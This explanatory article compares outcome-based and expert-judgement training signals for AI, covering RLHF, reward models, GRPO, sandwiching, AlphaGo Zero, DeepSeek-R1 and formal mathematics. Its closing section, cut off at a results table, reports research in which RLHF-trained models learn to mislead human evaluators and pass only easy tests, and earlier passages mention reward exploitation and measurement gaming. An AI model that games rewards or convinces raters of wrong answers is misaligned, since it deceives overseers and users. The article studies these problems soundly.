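# Training AI on real-world outcomes or on expert judgement: which signal can take a system beyond human expertise

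## What are the two training signals, and why does the choice between them matter?

In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts an AI system's internal numbers so that the system's output comes closer to some standard. The training signal is the information that supplies this standard. For example, the developers of a system that recommends shares to buy could ask experienced analysts to rate each recommendation on the day the system makes it. These ratings are an expert signal, a reward or label that records a qualified person's judgement of the system's work. The developers could also wait a year and reward the system according to how the share price changed. This reward is an outcome signal, which a program computes from what happened after the system acted.

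As long as the analysts pick stocks better than the system does, their ratings are a quick and sensible guide. But when the system may be better than every available analyst, a low rating could mean either that the pick is bad or that the analyst has missed something.

### How developers train a language model after pretraining

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on a very large amount of text, from which it learns to predict the next token. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge, but it continues a text instead of answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida,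 plant breeders' rights and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had received further training, answered in two sentences.

This further training is called post-training, and it usually starts with imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to assign a higher probability to each token in those responses. Imitation teaches form well but judgement poorly. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a self-published book on training with small budgets, describes a model that learned to use a search engine from thousands of expert examples, many of which showed a person searching again after thin results. On a real question, the model searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma concludes that an imitator can at best match its demonstrator. That is slightly too strict, since a model that imitates many people may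 average out their separate mistakes, but the procedure doesn't reward it for doing better than they did.

Reinforcement learning replaces copying with trial and scoring. The model writes several responses to a prompt, each response receives a number (the reward), and the training program makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the quantity to maximise as

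U(π) = E[ r(x, y)/c − D(π ‖ π_ref) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, π is the model in training, r is the reward and E is the average over prompts and responses. The term D measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, π_ref, and the constant c sets how heavily to penalize that movement. The penalty keeps the language fluent and discourages the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. The reward r can be an analyst's rating or a one-year return. The algorithm is the same either way, but the system may learn very different things.

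Reinforcement learning is also limited, with either signal, to strengthening behaviour that the model sometimes produces. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for writing one exact film quotation, with no credit for near misses. A model that started with a probability of about 3.5% of producing the quotation learned it after some 40 steps without progress, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. They also report that a sufficiently detailed and correct reward, with credit for partial progress, can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. A share's return after a year does not provide that detail, because it is a single number for a long chain of analysis.

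The reward can come from people, but they are too slow to score every response during training, so developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to do the scoring. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. In the standard version, it gives each response a score, and the predicted probability that people prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). It can then score millions of responses if necessary. The idea is older than language models of this kind, but Lambert credits OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model with establishing the standard recipe of imitation, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) presents the method as a way to capture subjective attributes such as human preference. Lambert calls the score at best a proxy for the true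 objective, and training that optimizes a proxy too strongly goes wrong.

A program can score some tasks without a learned judge, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. Advice, essays and investment memos can't be checked this way. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how developers now use rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to such open-ended work. A rubric lists explicit criteria for a response, a language model judges each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. Rubrics are a form of judgement, even though they resemble automatic checks, because somebody decided in advance what a good response contains. Verma points out that even a real automatic check, which can't be swayed by flattery, may still check the wrong thing.

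These choices matter more as reinforcement learning takes up more of the computing time spent on training. DeepSeek R1, an early model trained this way, used 147,000 hours of processor time for reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. Lambert expects that proportion to keep growing.

### Who judges, when, and with what information

The signals differ in who or what sets the score, when, and using what information. These differences give three cases.

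| | Who or what sets the score | When | Information used | Example: a stock pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight judgement | A person, or a model that predicts people's ratings | Before the consequences | The system's work and the rater's own knowledge | An analyst reads the case for buying and rates it today |
| Hindsight judgement | A person | After the consequences | The system's work and what followed | An analyst reviews the same case a year later, with the price history at hand |
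| Measured outcome | An instrument, a record or a formula | After the consequences | The measured quantity | A program computes the one-year return |

Most expert signals in use today are foresight judgements. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) calls them "human prejudgement", because the expert decides whether an action is good without seeing what it leads to. The essay proposes replacing them with "grounded rewards", signals that arise from the environment. For a health assistant, developers could build a reward from the user's resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity instead of having an expert rate the advice. The central argument for outcomes is the essay's claim that prejudgement puts a ceiling on performance, since the system cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. The essay supports this claim for health and education with reasoning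 and imagined assistants, and the actual successes it cites come from games, formal mathematics and similar settings with a clear reward.

A signal can come from a person without being an expert judgement. Silver and Sutton count a user's report that a cake was tasty, or that a headache hurts less, as a grounded reward. That seems right, because a patient who reports less pain is measuring an effect of the treatment. A doctor who later reads the file and decides that the treatment was sensible is judging it in hindsight, even though both speak after the event.

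Hindsight judgement has its own row because it can correct for luck. Suppose the system recommends a company for poor reasons and a surprise takeover bid doubles the share price. Training on the measured outcome rewards the pick in full, but an analyst looking back can see that the reasons had nothing to do with the gain. The analyst may also be too generous to a bad argument for a stock that happened to make money, because it is hard to judge a decision fairly once you know its result.

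### Two meanings of "outcome-based"

Researchers use "outcome-based" for two different things, which causes much confusion. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on supervising AI on hard tasks, uses it for evaluations in which you run a piece of code, or some other experiment, and see what happens. Training on mathematics works in a similar way. Clay and colleagues used final-answer supervision on a competition problem whose answer is 117, giving a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matched and 0 otherwise. Process supervision instead rewards the steps of the work. In another run on the same problem, a language model acting as judge gave partial credit for any of five valid parts of the solution.

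Checking a final answer in mathematics takes seconds, and it works because somebody already knew the answer or could write a test for it. Nobody knows today what a share will cost in a year. The return arrives late and depends on much besides the quality of the pick, so a sound decision can lose money. The success of final-answer supervision in mathematics is therefore only limited evidence about training on investment returns.

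Process feedback and foresight judgement are also not always the same. An analyst who rates a recommendation without reading the argument behind it is judging a final product, but is doing so before its outcome is known.

### From process to outcomes: the business adviser

In April 2022, Ought, a research organisation building AI tools for scientific literature review, described the choice as a spectrum. At one end, developers optimise the whole system for how well it does in practice. Ought's example is MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data. Training adjusts MuZero's three networks together to win games, so even the one that looks like a model of the world need not represent anything a person could interpret. At the other end, people trust a result because each step towards it makes sense. Archaeologists accept a date for the first stone tools,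 which no later event will ever confirm, because they can reason about the age of the surrounding sediment.

Many tasks allow either approach, as well as mixtures. Ought sketches a business adviser, a system that makes decisions about trades, product launches and hiring, in three versions:

- In the outcome-based version, developers train the system on business returns or other long-term measures, so that it comes to favour actions that look good in hindsight.
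- In the process-based version, the system imitates actions that look good to a human supervisor in foresight, and the supervisor has AI tools for a thorough evaluation beforehand.
- In the mixed version, people's advance judgement supplies several actions that look about equally good, and an opaque predictor of long-term results chooses among them.

Ought prefers process-based training. Many important tasks, such as forecasting over decades or setting policy, have outcomes that arrive too late to train on, if they arrive at all. A system rewarded for measured results also has an incentive to game the measurement. But Ought has acknowledged the pressure to train on outcomes. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on overall performance replaced the structured systems researchers began with. A firm whose AI adviser earns more after training on returns will find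 it hard to go back to training on a supervisor's opinion.

### When there is no better expert to ask

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021), written when Ajeya Cotra was a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known statement of the underlying problem. It starts from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. GPT-3 was trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. Cotra asks how people who understand less about illness than the model does could get it to give its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had succeeded.

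Cotra calls a model narrowly superhuman if it is better at one particular task than some large group of people, or than all people. For some tasks, such a model is not very hard to supervise. AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any human and probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good, but its training does not depend on their judgement. The rules determine who won, and with enough training that signal brings out the program's full ability. By contrast, Cotra calls health advice a fuzzy task because it has no adequate automatic training signal.

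Silver and Sutton's health assistant, which is rewarded based on heart rate and sleep, doesn't necessarily refute Cotra, because that reward may not be "adequate". It would miss the benefit of advice that takes twenty years to improve someone's health, or that sends them to a doctor with a lump no wristband can detect. Cotra also separates two limits on human supervision, one on the answers people can demonstrate and one on the answers they can recognise as better. People may recognise a better answer than they could give themselves, so the hard case is a model that has passed both limits.

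Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way to study this case before it arises. Researchers choose a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. They first train a version of the model with demonstrations and feedback from the experts. Then they try to match its performance using only the less capable group and whatever help they can devise. For example, people who cannot code might train a model to write short programs, or people fluent only in English might train one to translate into French. The help could be models that explain technical terms and summarise papers, or a procedure that splits a hard question among many people. The help works if the model trained by the less capable group performs as well as the expert-trained version.

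In a sandwiching test on stock-picking, hedge-fund analysts would train one model and assisted members of the public would train another. This is a reasonable test as long as the analysts know more than the model. Once the model can beat all of them, no group of people can supply better answers to check it against. Leike made the same point three years later, saying that at some stage there will be nobody left to pay for better labels. He added that real-world results cannot always replace those labels, because no one wants to find out whether an AI agent's plan would harm somebody by carrying it out.

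Cotra hoped that methods that had worked for many tasks, and for people of many levels of ability, would keep working when a model moved slightly past the best human. Her condition was that researchers keep the experts' knowledge out of the tools they give the amateurs. She also suggested a sandwich in which assisted analysts and assisted amateurs each train a stock-picking model. If the help is good enough, individual expertise should no longer matter and the two models should behave alike. Such agreement would be encouraging but hardly conclusive, since both groups could share a blind spot.

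Unlike most fuzzy tasks, stock-picking has a result that doesn't depend on an analyst's approval. Cotra proposed using this result as a check, by comparing a model trained by analysts who had assistance with one trained on which stocks went up over a year. However, she found it "scary" to think of relying entirely on such outcomes to train superhuman systems.

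## How can results teach a system what no expert knows?

Outcomes can correct a mistake that every expert makes, and that benefit has to be weighed against Cotra's unease about them. Suppose a system must learn how often shares in companies that have just bought back a tenth of their stock beat the market. The true figure is 50%. Analysts like buybacks, and their estimates average 55%, with individual estimates scattered about 10 percentage points around that. The system can learn from the analysts' estimates or from the record of which shares beat the market.

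### Shared error and random error

Each analyst's estimate equals the true probability, plus an error b that all the analysts share, plus an individual error with an average of zero and a variance of σe². If the system averages n estimates, the individual errors gradually cancel out. The shared error stays the same however many analysts the developers ask. The expected squared error is therefore

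b² + σe²/n

An outcome is 1 if the pick beats the market and 0 if it doesn't. A single outcome is a terrible estimate of a 50% chance, because it is always wrong by half. But it is too high as often as it is too low, so the average of n independent outcomes has no shared error, and its expected squared error is

σo²/n

where σo² is the variance of one outcome, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a 50% event. Outcomes become the better teacher once the second expression is smaller than the first, which happens when

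n > (σo² − σe²)/b²

In the buyback example σe is 0.1 and b is 0.05, so the threshold is 0.24/0.0025, or 96 cases. If the analysts' shared error were 2 percentage points, the threshold would be 600 cases. Improving on better experts therefore takes a longer record of results.

| Number of cases | Typical error when learning from analysts | Typical error when learning from outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 points | 15.8 points |
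| 96 | 5.1 points | 5.1 points |
| 1,000 | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 5.0 points | 0.5 points |

With ten cases, a developer is right to trust the analysts. Averaging also helps the system that learns from opinions, since a single analyst has a typical error of about 11 points. But the system can't get its typical error below 5 points by learning from opinions.

Silver and Sutton illustrate shared error by imagining a system trained on the expert answers of an earlier age. From the experts of 5,000 years ago, it might have learned to explain physical events by spirits, and from those of 300 years ago, by Newton's mechanics. Physicists arrived at quantum mechanics by running experiments that came out differently from what everybody expected, and asking more Newtonians would not have led them to it.

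### What the comparison assumes

The formula holds only for comparable, independent cases, which are rare in markets. If all the buybacks took place in a year that favoured companies with spare cash, their results partly reflect the same luck. Even a correlation of 0.01 between any two outcomes keeps the expected squared error of their average above 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. That is the square of the analysts' 5-point error, so in this example the average would never be more accurate than the analysts, however many outcomes the developers collected.

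The world also has to stay stable while the record grows. If buybacks used to succeed 60% of the time and now succeed 50% of the time, an average over the old cases overstates the current rate by 10 percentage points, and adding more old cases won't remove that shared error.

Finally, the outcome has to measure what the developers want. A client saving for retirement cares about returns over thirty years, but one-year returns may favour different companies. If this mismatch adds a constant error m to the outcomes, the b² in the threshold becomes b² − m². With m at 4 points and b at 5, the developers need about 267 cases instead of 96. If m is as large as b, no number of cases will make outcomes more accurate than expert judgement.

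### From a score to a change in behaviour

Estimating one probability is simpler than learning to act well. To improve its behaviour, a model has to try different things and find out which of them worked. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced when training a mathematics model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the version for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer:

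1. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt.
2. The checker gives each response a reward R, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each R and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. The program makes the tokens in responses with a positive advantage more likely and those in responses with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each update and penalizes movement away from the starting model.

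An attempt with a rarer result carries more weight. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, each scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If two are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If seven are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of only +0.38, while the wrong one has −2.65.

Subtracting the mean is useful when outcomes are noisy. If the eight attempts are stock picks made on the same day, it removes the effect of a boom that lifts every share equally, but not the effect of luck that affects only one company. However, the method needs a result for every attempt. Stock picks meet this requirement because exchanges publish the price of every share, including those nobody bought on the system's advice. Treatment plans don't, because a patient can follow only one of the eight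 and the results of the other seven can't be known.

When every attempt in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group, because all the advantages are zero. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of this as pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and N is the number of attempts in the group. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, it would learn nothing from 92% of groups of eight attempts. The small model that never learned Clay and colleagues' film quotation had the same problem, since it almost never produced a success to reinforce.

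### Which step deserved the credit?

As Lambert notes, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage when it works from a single final score, and a response can be thousands of tokens long. Imagine an investment memo with an excellent analysis of the company's accounts but a mistake about its debt. If the share price rises, training reinforces both. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The mistake should appear more often in memos with bad outcomes, so training will eventually discourage it, but it takes many memos for that to happen.

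Developers can make it easier to tell which steps led to a result by scoring the intermediate steps. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), GRPO with process supervision gives each token the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that follow it. The older Proximal Policy Optimization algorithm trains a second network to predict the eventual reward from a partly finished response, which helps show where an attempt went right or wrong. GRPO leaves out that network to save memory.

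Even with better credit assignment, the learner gets very little information. Song and colleagues write that a pass-or-fail check supplies one bit per attempt and nothing about what went wrong. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* compares this to a judge who likes a cake's ganache, wants more cherries and writes down only "4/5". The lab tested an alternative on drug design, in which a language model read a detailed report on the properties of candidate molecules and then revised them. On average, this needed 3.8 times fewer runs of a program that estimates how tightly a molecule binds to a protein than a reinforcement learning method built for the task. The language model was not itself trained, so the experiment shows how much a single score discards but not how to train on the rest. Song and colleagues did train models on written critiques, and these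 models beat standard GRPO on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing when tested without critiques.

The source of the explanation matters. An error log from a failed program records what happened, but a critic's account of why a stock pick failed is a judgement. If critics share a mistaken theory of the market, their shared error reintroduces the b² term.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, worked out mathematically how much it costs to learn from one score at the end. In their setting a learner takes H steps, sees one noisy number for the whole episode, and has to find a strategy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible. They give an algorithm that needs a number of episodes of the order of

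C_cov · H³/ε²

This bound leaves out logarithmic factors and a term for the variety of reward and value functions the algorithm considers. The coverability, C_cov, is low when different strategies pass through mostly the same situations, so trying one strategy gives information about the others. Doubling the number of steps, H, multiplies the bound by eight, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by four. The bound is only about H times larger than the one for a comparable method that receives a reward at every step. Chen and colleagues therefore call the two kinds of feedback almost equivalent when coverability is bounded.

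They also prove that the equivalence can fail badly. In one family of problems, the learner takes just two steps and the reward depends on d features. About d²/ε² episodes are enough if the learner sees a separate reward for each step, but the number needed grows exponentially with d if it sees only the total. Fitting a reward model to the totals and then optimising against it is the obvious remedy, but this can leave the learner stuck in situations that never produce informative data.

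Chen and colleagues count any end-of-episode score as outcome feedback, including a person's preference between two finished responses. The difficulty therefore also applies when an analyst gives a whole memo one mark. But developers can ask the analyst to go back and mark each paragraph, and they can't get paragraph-level marks from a share price.

### Go without human games

The best-known demonstration that results can take a system past every expert comes from the board game Go. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first trained its early AlphaGo programs to predict the moves of strong human players, then had them play against themselves. DeepMind gave a later program, AlphaGo Zero, only the rules. It started with random moves and learned solely from games against itself.

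*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) compares the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Human input to training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Expert moves, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Expert moves, then self-play | 3,739 |
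| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Human data and hand-designed features | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | The rules only | 5,185 |

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger version, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 to 11.

AlphaGo Zero's training method deals with credit assignment by giving the neural network a target for every move, even though the only reward is winning or losing. In each position, a search program guided by the network looks ahead through 1,600 simulations and usually finds a stronger move than the network would choose alone. Training adjusts the network to give more probability to the moves the search preferred and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network then makes later searches stronger.

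The ratings exaggerate how much DeepMind gained by dropping human data. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the gain in power and efficiency mainly to the new algorithm. AlphaGo Zero rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, but in Silver and colleagues' own tests, the new network design produced two gains of roughly 600 points each. AlphaGo Master, which shared the newer algorithm and design, trailed AlphaGo Zero by only 327 points. The earlier programs also learned from wins and losses after starting on human games, so the ratings don't compare learning only from experts with learning only from outcomes.

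In a separate experiment, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and was the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. This is good evidence against imitating experts as a way to surpass them. The experiment didn't test the other use of expert judgement, which is to train the program on professionals' ratings of its moves.

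The program also found things that no expert knew. It rediscovered several joseki, standard sequences of corner moves that professionals have worked out over generations, and later favored variations that nobody had recorded. But it was slow to master the ladder, a way of capturing stones that human beginners learn early.

### Checked mathematics and code

Language models can learn in a similar way when a program can check their answers. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped the usual imitation stage and trained a pretrained model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The accuracy reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. During training, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school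 students, and passed the average human competitor. It began to write longer solutions and to check and revise its own work without being shown how. It also reached the 80th percentile on Codeforces, a programming competition site.

Rewarding correct answers did little for qualities that the checker didn't measure. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read. When the developers added a few thousand examples of more readable, human-like reasoning, its examination score fell to 59.0%, which they attribute to the small size of that dataset. Further training brought the final model, DeepSeek-R1, to 79.8%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well people would like the answers to open-ended requests, DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 24.7 and the final model, whose training included human preferences, scored 87.6.

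With a proof checker, nobody needs to know the answer in advance. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, every step of a proof is code, and a small trusted program checks that the whole proof is valid. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned by trying to prove or disprove statements in Lean. It began by imitating human proofs. For the main stage of training, a language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million formal ones. Mistranslations did no harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

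At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a geometry program, it scored at the level of a silver medalist, though it needed days of computation and the contestants had only hours.

Neither result is beyond the best human mathematicians, and both are early milestones that don't show the method's limits in 2026. By then, reinforcement learning had become routine in language-model post-training. Song and colleagues call it the foundational technique of that stage, and they base their own work on the assumption that its weak point is how little information a one-bit reward gives the model.

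### Why games, proofs and tests are easy cases

Guo and colleagues say that hard questions, enough computing power and a reliable verifier matter more than human annotation. Most real tasks lack such a verifier. The proof checker Lean always gives the same verdict on the same proof, so one check is enough. The rules of Go don't change while the program is learning them, and winning is exactly what the program's designers wanted. Tests of computer code are less reliable, since a program can pass an incomplete set of tests and still be wrong.

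The number of cases a system can learn from also matters. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, about 19 every second, and a lost game cost only electricity. An AI investment adviser that waits a year for each result can't learn nearly as fast, and its exploratory mistakes lose people's money. Ought expects AI to exceed human ability much sooner at predicting consequences thirty minutes ahead than thirty years ahead, because shorter waits provide more results to learn from.

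### The era of experience

Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, believe the approach will spread well beyond games. They acknowledge that it stalled once before. By their account, reinforcement learning mastered simulated worlds with precise rewards but did not carry over to open-ended problems, and researchers turned to language models trained on human data. These models were far more general, but Silver and Sutton think they lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves.

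The proposed agents would learn continuously over months or years, instead of in short conversations, and would accept steps that bring no immediate benefit. Each would build a model that predicts the effects of its actions, such as how a user's sleep will change after joining a gym, and correct the model when a prediction is wrong. A separate network would choose which measurements to reward, combining signals such as heart rate and step count according to the user's goal and adjusting the combination over time based on the user's satisfaction. The system would therefore still use people's judgement, as a small amount of feedback on what to aim for.

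Averaging expert ratings can cancel the raters' individual errors, but not the errors they share. Those shared errors limit a system trained on the ratings, though it may still do much better than any one rater. This is a narrower claim than Silver and Sutton's, who call the ceiling imposed by human prejudgement "impenetrable".

Silver and Sutton's later work has extended their case more than it has tested it. Silver co-wrote the AlphaProof paper, which presents the system as proof of what learning from grounded experience can do, but the essay had already used AlphaProof's Olympiad result as an example. Sutton presented the argument in a recorded conference talk, Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). NUS News reports in *Experience beats knowledge* that he has also predicted the world will come to see large language models as a "momentary fixation".

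The main practical obstacle, which Silver and Sutton acknowledge in their essay, is that real-world results take time. A new drug still needs trials, even if an AI system helped to design it. They count this delay as a possible safety benefit, because it may slow the pace at which AI systems improve themselves. For an investment adviser the delay is a problem, since the market may have changed by the time the ninety-sixth comparable result comes in.

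## How far can expert judgement take a system beyond the experts?

Expert ratings avoid this delay. They pass on the errors that all the experts share, but a system that learns only from people's answers and ratings can still outperform the people who supplied them. How far it can go depends on whom it has to beat. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, compares the squared error of a system's answers with that of a group of people, and defines four levels of "superhuman":

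- **Weak:** the system's error is no larger than the average of the individual people's errors.
- **Medium:** it is no larger than the error of the group's averaged answer.
- **Strong:** it is no larger than the error of the best individual.
- **Super-strong:** the system does at least as well as someone who could pick the best person for each question.

An investor with access to every analyst could ask a different one about each company, so a system has to meet the super-strong standard to be better than all of them together.

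### Consistency and pooling

The easiest way to beat an expert is to be more consistent, because people often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1970 experiment in which Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's decisions, without using the true diagnoses. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it weighed the test results the same way every time.

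A system can also combine the knowledge of specialists. People tend to write about what they know, so a language model that predicts the typical answer will sound like an entomologist when asked about insects and like a hydrologist when asked about rivers. This fails in subjects like astrology, where the people who write the most know the least. It also fails when specialists answer questions outside their fields. Cunningham conjectures that if two specialists each answered every possible question, the model would learn the average of their beliefs and do worse in each specialist's field than that specialist would. Developers risk the same problem if they ask every analyst to rate every industry.

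A system that pools specialists' knowledge can even answer a question that none of them can. Cunningham proves this for a simple case, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a company's return depends on three features, each of which adds a fixed amount if present and subtracts the same amount if absent. One analyst has seen a company with all three features return 6% and a company lacking only the second return 2%, so the second feature must be worth 2 points, half the difference. Another analyst has seen the same 6% company and one lacking only the third feature, which returned 4%, so the third must be worth 1 point. A system that learns from both can work out what neither analyst could alone, that the first feature is worth 3 points and that a company with only that feature will return 3 − 2 − 1 = 0%.

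In Cunningham's view, consistency and pooling can easily meet every standard except the super-strong one, which requires something more, such as combining facts in this way. The evidence for that was thin in 2023, when Cunningham could not find a clear example of a question that a language model answered reliably and no person could. Many tests would have missed such an example because they count any departure from human answers as an error.

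Cunningham also suggests that a model trained on astronomers' records might detect a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. That seems possible, but the model would be learning from recorded observations, which are closer to outcomes than to expert judgement.

### Recognising better work

Cotra noted that people may recognise a better answer than they could give themselves. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a puzzle that asks for one word connected with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find "sky" quickly, but everyone accepts it once they hear it. Fischer and Kasparov saw patterns on the chessboard that other grandmasters could not find, yet even weaker players could see that an idea was right when someone led them through it.

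This gap gives ratings an advantage over demonstrations. Cunningham attributes the gap to tacit knowledge, which people use in judging but can't put into words. A reader may recognize a persuasive paragraph without being able to say what makes it persuasive. Once a model can predict the reader's ratings, a program can search many possible paragraphs for the one with the highest predicted rating. In an early experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, people preferred summaries from a model trained on human ratings to human-written ones 70% of the time. Cunningham cautions that the raters had explicit criteria, while the people who wrote the summaries may have been aiming at something else.

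*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 machine-learning conference, examines why it helps to learn a judge first. Developers who know which of two summaries people preferred can train the language model on those pairs directly, or they can train a reward model first and use it to rank new summaries. The detour cannot add information about what people want, and the paper proves that under idealised conditions both routes end at the same model. In practice the detour worked better. The experiments measured how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred a model's summary to a human-written one:

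| Training | Smaller model (1.4 billion parameters) | Larger model (2.8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Direct training on the preferred and rejected summaries | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Reward model first, then training on new summaries it ranked | 56.1% | 60.8% |

The paper's favoured explanation is that a rule for telling good summaries from bad ones is simpler than a rule for writing good ones, so a model can learn it from less data. The second stage then only has to search among ways of writing that score well under that rule. According to the paper, this hypothesis held up best in its tests but has not been proven.

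The difference in difficulty between checking work and producing it is smaller in stock-picking than in mathematics. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but an analyst reviewing a recommendation to buy must answer nearly the same question as the analyst who wrote it, which is whether the price is too low. Kahneman and Klein note that analysts may be good at judging whether a company will succeed without being good at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

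### When an expert's judgement deserves trust

Kahneman studied how intuition goes wrong, and Klein studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. Yet they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment has to be regular enough that observable cues reliably indicate what will happen, and the person needs long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Training on these nurses' judgement would therefore give a system access to knowledge that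 was missing from textbooks.

The nurses had learned it from what happened to earlier babies. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise say that experience produces expertise only if it provides immediate and accurate feedback. Expert judgement therefore partly reflects past outcomes, and training on it lets a system benefit from years of results without waiting for them again. But results that arrive too slowly to train a machine have usually also arrived too slowly to train an expert's intuition. Experts in these fields can still reason from evidence and known mechanisms, as Ought's archaeologists do when they date a stone tool, but their hunches deserve little weight.

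Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was often right about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he was spreading the infection himself. Experts' confidence isn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman was sure he could tell which candidates would do well in training, even after the statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

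Most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be reliable on unpaid invoices but much less so on signs of fraud. Developers should therefore ask whether an expert has had good feedback on the particular judgement they want to train on, since a general reputation is weak evidence of that.

Kahneman and Klein say people can hardly develop skill at predicting the price of individual shares, because the price should already reflect any useful public information. If that were strictly true, outcomes couldn't teach a system to pick stocks either. But they allow that some environments contain regularities too weak for people to notice or apply consistently, and that an algorithm can use these to do somewhat better than chance. Training on outcomes can add the most in these environments.

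### When a model learns to convince its raters

The gap between recognising and producing good work also creates a danger, because training on raters' approval rewards wrong answers that look right to them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human feedback (RLHF) makes this worse.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether the work came from before or after the training.

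For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and the other on people's ratings of arguments for this kind of question. For the programming task, they had too few ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

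| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
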